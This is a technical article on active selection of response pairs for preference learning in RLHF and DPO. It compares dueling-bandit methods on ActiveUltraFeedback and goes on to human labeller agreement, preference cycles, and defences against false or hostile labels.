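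The judge scores each response separately, from 1 to 5, on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the response with the higher average wins. The labels therefore lack the random variation that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

Melikidze and colleagues use each finished dataset to train both a reward model and a DPO policy. Both start from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. They test the reward models on RewardBench 2 and the policies on GSM8K, TruthfulQA, AlpacaEval 2.0 and IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

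### How each method picks a pair

Four of the nine methods ignore the ensemble:

- Random picks any two responses.
- UltraFeedback has the judge score four random responses, then pairs the best with one of the other three.
- MaxMin has the judge score all 30 and pairs the best with the worst.
- DeltaQwen always pairs a response from Qwen3-32B with one from Qwen3-0.6B. It assumes that the larger model's response is better, so it needs no label.

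The other five methods use the ensemble's bounds. Suppose a prompt has four responses:

| Response | Lower bound | Estimated reward | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| C | −1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| D | −3.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

Infomax picks C and D, because their duel has the most uncertain outcome. C's chance of winning could be anywhere from 38% to 99%.

Double Thompson sampling here draws each response's reward at random from between its lower and upper bounds. It almost always picks A and B, because the upper bounds of C and D are below B's lower bound.

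MaxMinLCB, which Pásztor and colleagues proposed in 2024, picks the response with the best worst case, then pairs it with the opponent most likely to beat it. A's chance of beating B is at least 40%, and B's chance of beating A is at least 31%, so the rule picks A and pairs it with B.

The two new rules are double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) and DeltaUCB. DRTS picks its first response by the same random draw as double Thompson sampling, then draws again and picks the response with the lowest value. In the example, the first response is A 78% of the time and B otherwise, and the second is D 98% of the time. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference in value that the bounds allow, which here is A and D, with a difference of up to 6.3. Both rules still explore, because a response with wide bounds can look very good or very bad.

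### Results of ActiveUltraFeedback

The table gives the average score of the preferred and rejected responses in each dataset, and the gain over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages the four policy benchmarks.

| Method | Responses scored per prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gain with DPO | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
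| UltraFeedback | 4 | 4.75 | 3.81 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Infomax | 2 | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

With DPO, all three existing dueling-bandit rules did worse than random selection. With reward models, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB also did worse, but infomax did about as well as random selection.

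Melikidze and colleagues report that 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better DPO policies than 60,000 pairs from random selection, the UltraFeedback method or the existing bandit rules. They therefore claim to match earlier results with as little as one-sixth of the data. The saving could be smaller if random selection reaches its final score well before 60,000 pairs. For reward models, they needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

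The gains of the new rules in the table are also somewhat inflated. The team tried 12 combinations of settings for each active rule and kept the one with the best benchmark results, separately for DPO and reward models. Random selection had no settings to tune. When they repeated the pipeline with five random seeds, the average DPO gain was 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still far above random selection. But the reward-model gains fell to 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the 27.8 points from the single run of random selection. The negative result for the older bandit rules is more convincing, because they did worse than random selection with DPO despite the same tuning.

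In the repeated runs, almost 90% of DRTS's lead over random selection came from TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval. DRTS gained more than random selection on GSM8K (5.7 points versus 2.4) but less on IFEval (2.5 versus 2.8).

MaxMin is designed to pick the same kind of pair as DRTS but requires scores for all 30 responses. Its DPO gain is about the same as DRTS's average over repeated runs. This suggests that the ensemble mainly saves scoring and doesn't find better pairs. It is unclear how much the ensemble's uncertainty estimates help, because the experiment didn't test simply pairing the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards.

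The ensemble also started with an advantage because its networks use features from a reward model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which had already been trained on a large collection of preferences. The count of one-sixth does not include those earlier labels.

### The delta learning hypothesis

DRTS and DeltaUCB build on work by Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025). *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that a model can learn from the difference in quality (the delta) between two responses even if neither is better than what the model can already write.

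The simplest test counted bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 headings per response on average. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, because the model copied them. DPO on pairs in which a three-heading response was preferred to a two-heading one raised it to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. DPO had evidently taught the model to use more headings, but the pairs didn't indicate how many were enough.

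In a larger test, Geng and colleagues started from the same Tülu 3 model as ActiveUltraFeedback and trained it to prefer responses from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to those from one with 1.5 billion. This raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it instead on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which had responses from stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, raised the average to 63.0.

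A version of the hypothesis also provably holds for logistic regression, in which each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space. A model's accuracy increases with the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one. For example, a student with a cosine of 0.8 is right about 80% of the time, while two teachers with cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 are right about 67% and 60% of the time. Subtracting the weaker teacher's direction from the stronger one's leaves a component of 0.2 along the true direction, so training on the difference can improve the student.

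The difference also contains the teachers' errors. In high dimensions, these are usually almost unrelated to the student's errors, so they barely reinforce them. Training for too long can still make the student learn the teachers' errors. The errors of real language models may also overlap more than random directions would, since the models learn from similar text.

A larger delta doesn't always help. Across 21 pairs of Qwen models, the benefit leveled off at a delta of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Pairing the 72-billion-parameter model with the 32- or 14-billion one made the Tülu model worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO lowered the probability of both responses, which does more harm when both are much better than the model's own responses.

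Melikidze and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as minimizing regret requires, but paired them with each other, so the training data had few examples of what to avoid. Infomax failed with DPO because it often chose responses from small, erratic models whose quality was hard to predict, so even the preferred responses were mediocre.

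Another possible explanation is the quality of the preferred responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that this quality limits how well DPO can do, and that contrast helps mainly because it tends to come with better preferred responses. The ActiveUltraFeedback scores don't fit this explanation well. Double Thompson sampling had better preferred responses than DRTS but a much smaller gain. DeltaQwen's preferred responses were about as good as random selection's, but its gain with DPO was three times as large. Researchers have not settled the question, and *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) cites some studies that favor large differences between responses and others that favor small ones.

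### Why a predictable label can still be useful

The success of lopsided pairs seems to contradict the statistical argument, also made in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) and *Reviving The Classics* (2025), that predictable labels contain little information. In the four-response example, a label for A against B contains about 37 times as much information about the pair's difference in reward as a label for A against D.

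Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue most directly for labeling near-ties. They aim to predict the winner of every pair in a pool, so a pair needs more labels only while its winner is in doubt. In the example, the bounds put A's lead over D between 3.7 and 6.3, and its lead over B between −0.4 and 0.8. The range for A and D is more than twice as wide, but another label on that pair can't change the predicted winner. Zhao and Jun also criticize the suboptimality gap for covering only the best response, since a reward model has to rank the others too. They report better reward-model accuracy than existing active methods on real preference datasets.

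Both arguments can be right because a comparison can both measure the reward and serve as a training example for the policy. If the ensemble predicts with near certainty that A beats D, the label adds very little to the reward estimate. But the policy hasn't been trained on that comparison yet, so DPO can still use it to make responses like A more likely and responses like D less likely. In a simple bandit problem, the reward estimate determines the policy, so the policy already reflects whatever the estimate has learned.

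Labels on lopsided pairs are also more reliable. At the start of training, DPO gives every pair the same weight. If the label is right with probability *p*, correct and incorrect labels partly cancel, leaving on average a fraction 2p − 1 of the effect of a correct label. This fraction is 10% for A against B, where *p* is 0.55, and 99% for A against D. The Qwen judge gives consistent labels, so this calculation applies to it only loosely, but a small difference in its scores could still favor the worse response. On a set of AlpacaEval comparisons, the judge agreed with human annotators 63% of the time.

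If the winner is this predictable, the developer may not need to pay for the label. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel their pairs of responses from 3-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter models, and it chose the larger model's response in 80.5% of cases. Training on the GPT-4o labels gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 when they assumed that the larger model's response was better. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the best DPO result came from DeltaQwen, which uses no labels. An obvious next experiment is to run DRTS and let the ensemble label the pairs it can predict with high confidence. This might not work, because policies trained on another reward model's labels did much worse in early tests by Melikidze and colleagues.

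The difference between measuring the reward and training the policy also helps to explain why infomax succeeded at DeepMind. Asghari and colleagues used the selected pairs to improve a reward model, then used that model's scores to train the policy on other responses. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the policy trained directly on the pairs that infomax had selected. When Melikidze and colleagues trained reward models instead, infomax scored higher than random selection on three of four prompt sets, but by only two or three points.

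### Other prompts and training algorithms

Melikidze and colleagues repeated the DPO experiment with 80,000 Skywork prompts, a combination of the Skywork and UltraFeedback prompts, and 272,000 prompts from Tülu 3. They also tried two alternatives to DPO on the UltraFeedback prompts. IPO maximizes the win rate against a fixed policy, and SimPO adjusts the implicit reward for the length of the response. The table shows the average gain on the same four benchmarks, in percentage points:

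| Method | Skywork, DPO | Combined, DPO | Tülu 3, DPO | UltraFeedback, IPO | UltraFeedback, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.3 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| MaxMin | 10.8 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 14.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 14.9 | 14.5 | 12.4 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
| Infomax | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −26.4 | 1.3 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 12.8 | 10.3 |
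| MaxMinLCB | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| DRTS | 10.1 | 8.8 | 10.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| DeltaUCB | 9.5 | 10.5 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 17.5 |

With DPO, the three older bandit rules do worse than random selection on every prompt set, while the two new ones do much better than random.

The choice of training algorithm makes a larger difference. With SimPO, random selection trails DRTS by only 1.5 points, about the standard deviation between SimPO runs. With IPO, double Thompson sampling matches random selection, so pairs of strong responses can be useful with some training methods. But MaxMinLCB, whose pairs have similar scores, gains almost nothing with IPO, so the size of the quality difference can't be the whole explanation. Infomax with IPO produced a broken model that solved almost no GSM8K problems.

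Choosing pairs at random and training with SimPO gives a higher average than any selection method with DPO, though DRTS with DPO is ahead if AlpacaEval is excluded. A developer who has only tried DPO might still gain as much from changing the training algorithm as from changing how to choose pairs.

### What happens with fewer models

Standard RLHF usually compares responses from one model, so it may not offer the large differences in quality that DRTS needs. Melikidze and colleagues tested DRTS with smaller pools:

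| Models in the pool | Gain with DPO |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 11.2 |
| 15 largest | 1.7 |
| 15 smallest | 7.3 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 9.0 |

With only the 15 largest models, DRTS gained less than random selection did with all 30. There is no random baseline for the smaller pool, so DRTS might still have an advantage there. But most of its large gain with all 30 models depends on having some weak responses to reject.

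The mixed pool of ten models also requires fewer responses. For 10,000 labels, DRTS generates 300,000 responses with all 30 models but would generate 100,000 with ten. Random selection needs only 120,000 responses for 60,000 labels. The 9.0-point gain is for the full dataset, however, and might be smaller with 10,000 labels.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) directly compared random selection with APL on one model's own responses and found little benefit from looking for large reward differences. APL is the active method that had lost its advantage on a larger model in the SEA experiments. It first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses have the highest entropy, where the policy spreads its probability over many possible responses. It then picks the pairs with the largest difference in DPO's implicit reward.

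One study trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, selecting response pairs either with APL or at random. The prompts covered helpfulness, harmlessness and general instructions, and the labels came from several reward models and from GPT-5 models. APL had no consistent advantage in win rate, and each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took about 20 times as long as with random selection. For Qwen3-1.7B, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, APL did worse than random selection.

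Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern model's own responses already provide good training pairs, so choosing among them adds little. APL's selection rule may also be at fault. High entropy shows that the policy could answer in many ways, which doesn't mean it is uncertain which answer is better. The implicit rewards also start at zero, so they can't identify lopsided pairs until training has begun. The study is therefore good evidence against APL, but not against methods that measure epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble.

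On the harmlessness task, Gemma-2B kept more of its general ability with APL than with random selection. Some runs with random selection lost much of that ability. Their average change on standard benchmarks was −9.6 points with one judge and −12.4 with another, with standard deviations of about 15 points. With APL, the model lost almost nothing. According to the abstract, however, APL fails to prevent such collapses significantly better than random selection. The benefit is uncertain because the random runs varied so much, but it could matter to a developer who can do only one run.

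### Other recent comparisons

Other studies do find that active selection helps. *ActiveDPO* (Lin et al., 2026) uses the language model being trained to choose the data, and reports better results than existing selection methods across several models and preference datasets. Its selection rule accounts for what that model still has to learn, unlike random selection or a separate ensemble.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) also found a clear benefit from active selection, but for process reward models, which judge each step of a solution instead of comparing two responses. The choice between close and lopsided pairs therefore doesn't arise. With 256,000 examples each, active selection consistently beat random selection on ProcessBench, a test of finding mistakes in reasoning. Training loss was also higher with active selection, which suggests that the selected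 examples were harder.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mainly used simulated labellers, but it also tested several methods on crowdworkers' comparisons for simulated control tasks. No method did better with active selection than with random selection. None of them predicted the crowdworkers' preferences well either, so the problem may be how the methods model people's answers rather than which comparisons they choose.

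## Human labellers and the assumptions of the model

In the main dialogue experiments, the labels came either from a model or from answers that people had given earlier. An active learner in real use would send people new queries, often ones whose answers it couldn't predict. Lin et al. needed labels for new queries in their work on ActiveDPO, because their language model kept generating responses that had no labels in the original human datasets. Hiring annotators for every round would have cost too much, so they trained a reward model on the existing labels and used it to label the new responses. A reward model applies one reward function to every query, which a group of people may not do.

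### How often people agree

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the 2022 paper that introduced HH, compared the choices of crowdworkers with those of Anthropic researchers. Ouyang and colleagues screened the labellers for InstructGPT and measured agreement among them. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers gave either one overall preference or separate judgements of helpfulness and safety. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues had graduate students recheck votes from a public website where visitors compare models.

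Two studies look at whole conversations. *AttuneBench* (2026) tests emotional intelligence and reports on three raters. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators judged each of 175 pairs of dialogues.

| Source | Who judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers and crowdworkers | About 63% |
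| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers, and a separate group who produced no training data | 72.6% and 77.3% |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | Crowdworkers | 61.7% |
| *Safe RLHF*, helpfulness and safety apart | Crowdworkers | 69.0% and 66.5% |
| Chiang and colleagues | Website visitors and experts | 73% to 83% |
| Chiang and colleagues | Pairs of experts | 79% and 90% |
| *AttuneBench* | Three raters, two at a time | 49% to 63% |
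| *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* | Two annotators, leaving out ties | 65.1% |

Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time. If each independently picks the better response with probability *p*, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% then means that each is right about 84% of the time, and 63% means about 76%. The highest agreement figures, from Chatbot Arena, come from comparisons of GPT-4-Turbo with much weaker models, and two people could agree on most of these just by always choosing GPT-4-Turbo.

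Published datasets can look more consistent than the labels a developer would receive during collection. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), up to five annotators scored each response, and the team kept the scores of the three who agreed most. Together with further quality checks, this raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Selection alone can raise agreement. If five people flip coins to choose between two responses, at least three always agree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for about 40,000 comparisons, but this is a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements only lightly.

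Simulated labellers can also be too consistent. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, people agreed with two language-model judges 76.3% of the time, excluding ties, which was more often than they agreed with each other. One would expect this if the models give roughly the average person's answer with fewer lapses. DeepMind's 2024 experiment avoided this problem by drawing its simulated labels at random, which made them about as inconsistent as the labels from the people who labelled HH. However, the noise in the simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, which may not be true of the noise in people's labels.

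### What a close call costs

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found that researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing an early model's summary with one written by a person, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy. Active methods that draw both responses from the current policy require this second, harder kind of comparison.

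After the researchers discussed their comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, so most of the disagreement wasn't a fixed difference in taste. Taking the majority of three labels takes less effort than discussion and raised labellers' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but it triples the number of labels.

Suppose that people pick the better response 55% of the time on one pair and 80% of the time on another. If the learner starts with no idea which response is better, one label provides this many bits of information about it:

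1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

| | Right 55% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Information about which response is better | 0.007 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Labels needed for a majority vote that is right 95% of the time | About 270 | 7 |
| Information about the reward difference, p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Finding the winner of the close pair takes about 38 times as many labels. But under the Bradley-Terry model, each label on that pair gives about 1.5 times as much information about the size of the reward difference. Choosing close pairs can therefore be worthwhile despite their noisy labels, if the goal is to fit a reward model and the Bradley-Terry model holds.

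That advantage disappears if near-ties take more than about 1.5 times as long to judge. They probably do take longer, since labellers have to search for a difference, but this is a guess. The calculation also assumes that the disagreement is random.

### Trials with live people

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used active learning with human labellers, though not for dialogue. Contractors watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip, usually in three to five seconds. An ensemble of three reward models scored ten times as many pairs as the contractors saw, and the algorithm sent the contractors the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

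However, the test of this rule against random queries used a program instead of people to give answers according to the true reward. On some tasks, choosing queries by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random. A later dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, investigated these mixed results and found that the benefit of active selection depends on two properties that vary strongly with the environment and task.

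Christiano and colleagues compared human and synthetic labels. On the robot tasks, human labels were typically between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient. On most Atari games, they often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Each human result came from a single run. One possible cause of the gap is that contractors worked at uneven rates, so their labels could bunch together in a narrow part of the game. Synthetic labels don't have this problem because a program answers immediately, but any method that queries people while the policy trains could have it.

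Chatbot Arena has chosen comparisons for live users on a much larger scale, with about 240,000 votes by January 2024. It ranks models and doesn't train them. Visitors write the prompts and the site picks two models to answer, so it controls the pair but not the context. The sampling rule that Chiang and colleagues propose favors pairs for which one more vote would narrow the confidence interval most. Each pair's probability is proportional to

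√(v/n) − √(v/(n + 1))

where *n* is the number of votes so far and *v* measures their variance. If the variances are equal, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as one with 400.

A simulation tested the adaptive rule on artificial votes drawn from Bradley-Terry scores, which were fitted to 213,576 real votes. To estimate the win rates between pairs to a given precision, the rule needed 4,400 votes, compared with 6,800 for random sampling. For the models' scores, it needed 16,400 instead of 17,200. The gain for scores may be small because each score pools votes against many opponents, so random sampling already estimates it fairly well.

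Live voters can also change how they judge responses. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies rising standards using Arena votes, many of them on fixed versions of models. If people become equally harsh on both responses, the change cancels out of a comparison, but if they come to value different things, a learner that pools old and new labels will estimate their preferences wrongly.

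No trial appears to have compared active with random collection by training a dialogue model on people's answers to new queries. Melikidze and colleagues leave human annotation to future work. The closest recent evidence is the 2026 study of simulated control tasks, in which active selection had no advantage when crowdworkers made the comparisons.

### One reward for everyone

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as random error that is most common when the two responses are close in quality. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs on which annotators chose different responses and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. Such pairs made up 24% of HelpSteer2.

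Suppose that 60% of labellers always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. A labeller drawn at random picks the short answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4, the same as if every labeller were nearly indifferent. ADPO requests labels when the predicted difference is small, so it would keep requesting them for such pairs. A rule based on epistemic uncertainty would eventually stop requesting labels, but the policy would still give 40% of people the answer they like less. The learner can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one only if it records who gave each label.

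The choice of labellers also matters in practice. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a test on 209 comparisons in which trained in-house annotators agreed with an AI labeller 64% of the time, compared with 44% for annotators hired from the general public. Annotators could also call a tie, so choosing at random among the three options would produce agreement about a third of the time. An experiment with a simulated labeller may therefore predict the results for one workforce better than for another.

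*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that choose the labeller together with the conversation. Suppose a labeller's reliability multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the difference is 0.2, a labeller with reliability 1 prefers the higher-reward response 55% of the time, and one with reliability 3 prefers it 65% of the time. If both reliabilities are known, a label from the more reliable labeller contains about eight times as much information about the difference. But a learner that estimates reliability from how often labellers agree with the majority will tend to avoid labellers whose tastes consistently differ from the majority's.

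### Cycles and the meaning of "best"

Divided preferences can leave a prompt with no best response. Suppose that there are three responses and three groups of labellers:

| Share of labellers | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 30% | A, B, C |
| 40% | B, C, A |
| 30% | C, A, B |

Every labeller is consistent, but together they prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. Theorists have several definitions of a winner for such cases:

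- There is no Condorcet winner here, because every response loses to one of the others.
- A Copeland winner wins the most head-to-head contests. Each response wins one, so all three tie.
- A von Neumann winner is a randomized policy that beats or ties every response on average. Here it picks A and B 40% of the time each and C 20% of the time.

AE-Borda would choose B, the Borda winner. APO-Gen relies on a Condorcet winner, and its result here would depend on the order of its queries. If it compared A with B first, it would discard B, then discard A after comparing A with C.

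If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the choice of pairs affects only how quickly the learner finds the true rewards. With this cycle, it also affects which rewards the learner ends up with. If the learner compares all three pairs equally often, the fitted rewards rank B first, then C, then A. If it never compares C with A, the fitted rewards rank A first and C last, and predict that A beats C 78% of the time, when the true rate is 30%.

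When preferences form a cycle, the fitted ranking can depend on how often each pair is compared. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's weight by the probability of choosing its pair, so that the fitted scores estimate the result of comparing all pairs equally often. This correction doesn't remove the cycle.

### Preferences without a reward

Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study a model that allows cycles:

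P(a beats a′ | x) = μ(φ(x, a)ᵀ Θ φ(x, a′))

Here μ is a link function such as the logistic function, φ is a known feature vector, and Θ is an unknown matrix. Θ changes sign when transposed, so a response ties with itself and the two win probabilities in a pair add up to one.

For example, suppose the features of A, B and C are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and Θ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The expression inside μ is then the sine of the angle from one vector to the next, which is 0.87. With the logistic link, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, and no reward function could produce these probabilities.

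The target is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat on average. Without a penalty for deviating from a reference policy, this equilibrium is the von Neumann winner. A language model suits this goal because it can already give different answers to the same prompt.

Lee and colleagues analyze a greedy method that plays the equilibrium for its current estimate of Θ against responses from a fixed exploration policy. Omitting constants and the factor κ, its regret is at most the smaller of

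η · d⁴ · (log T)² / C and d² · √(T/C) · log T

where a larger η means a lighter penalty and *C* measures how evenly the exploration policy covers the *d* feature directions. The first bound holds for a broad class of penalties, while earlier results of this kind relied on KL.

These guarantees are weak at realistic sizes. *C* is at most 1/d, so with 100 features the second bound is at least 100,000 · √T, even without its logarithm. Without a penalty, a policy can lose at most 0.5 per round, so this bound is uninformative for at least the first 40 billion rounds. The theorem also doesn't support active selection, because prompts arrive at random and the coverage assumption sets aside exploration.

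It is also unclear how often people's preferences over chat responses form cycles. The evidence Lee and colleagues cite for intransitive preferences dates from 1954 and 1969.

### False and hostile labels

An active learner puts more weight on each answer, so a wrong answer can do more damage. In the example with one odd prompt among 10,000, APO could find the right policy with two labels because the labeller was almost never wrong. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which makes about 5% of labels wrong even on obvious pairs. At that rate, the two labels would both be right only about 90% of the time.

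The reward model's loss allows for false labels by never letting the predicted probability of any answer fall below 5%. A false label can therefore add at most 3.0 to the log-loss. Without this floor, a false label would add 6.9 when the model gives the other answer a 99.9% probability, and it would change the rewards much more.

Random labelling errors are easier to handle than deliberately false labels. One defence in bandit theory gives a label less weight when the learner was more uncertain about the duel, so that no single label can move the estimate far. But this also reduces the benefit of active selection, which seeks out uncertain duels.

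Another approach is to look for suspicious users. Chiang and colleagues compare each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models, combine the results over a user's votes, and flag the user if the pattern is too unlikely. They tested this on 25 users who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts and 25 normal ones. At the stricter of two settings, the test flagged 13 of the anomalous users, missed the other 12, and flagged one normal user. The paper describes the results as a true positive rate of about 90%, but that is the share of flagged users who were anomalous.

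Detecting saboteurs would be harder in active RLHF, because a comparison of two newly written responses has no earlier votes to check against, and a sincere labeller with unusual tastes can look much like a saboteur.

### Whose prompts the labels represent

Active prompt selection also changes the mix of topics in the labelled data. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was about 0.50 for law and regulation but 0.35 for the arts and 0.37 for daily life. A rule that selects for disagreement would collect too many labels on the arts and daily life, whereas one that selects lopsided pairs could collect too few.

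Mehta and colleagues judge a policy by the prompt on which it does worst, so they don't count an unrepresentative sample of prompts as a fault. But it matters to a developer who cares about the average user, because a reward model that can't fit every topic equally well will best fit the topics with the most labels.

Weighting the labels can correct a mismatch between the labelled prompts and users' prompts. Suppose that 10% of users' prompts are technical but half of 1,000 labels are on technical prompts. Each technical label then gets a weight of 0.2 and each other label a weight of 1.8. The weighted sample has the same share of technical prompts as the users' prompts, but if the labels are equally noisy, it estimates an average only as precisely as about 610 equally weighted labels would.

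Weights work only if every prompt has some chance of selection. AE-Borda and APO always take the most uncertain prompt, so weights can't correct for the prompts they skip. A developer could draw a fifth of the prompts uniformly from users' traffic and sample the rest with known probabilities set by the active rule. Every prompt would then keep at least a fifth of its ordinary chance of selection, so no label would need a weight above five.
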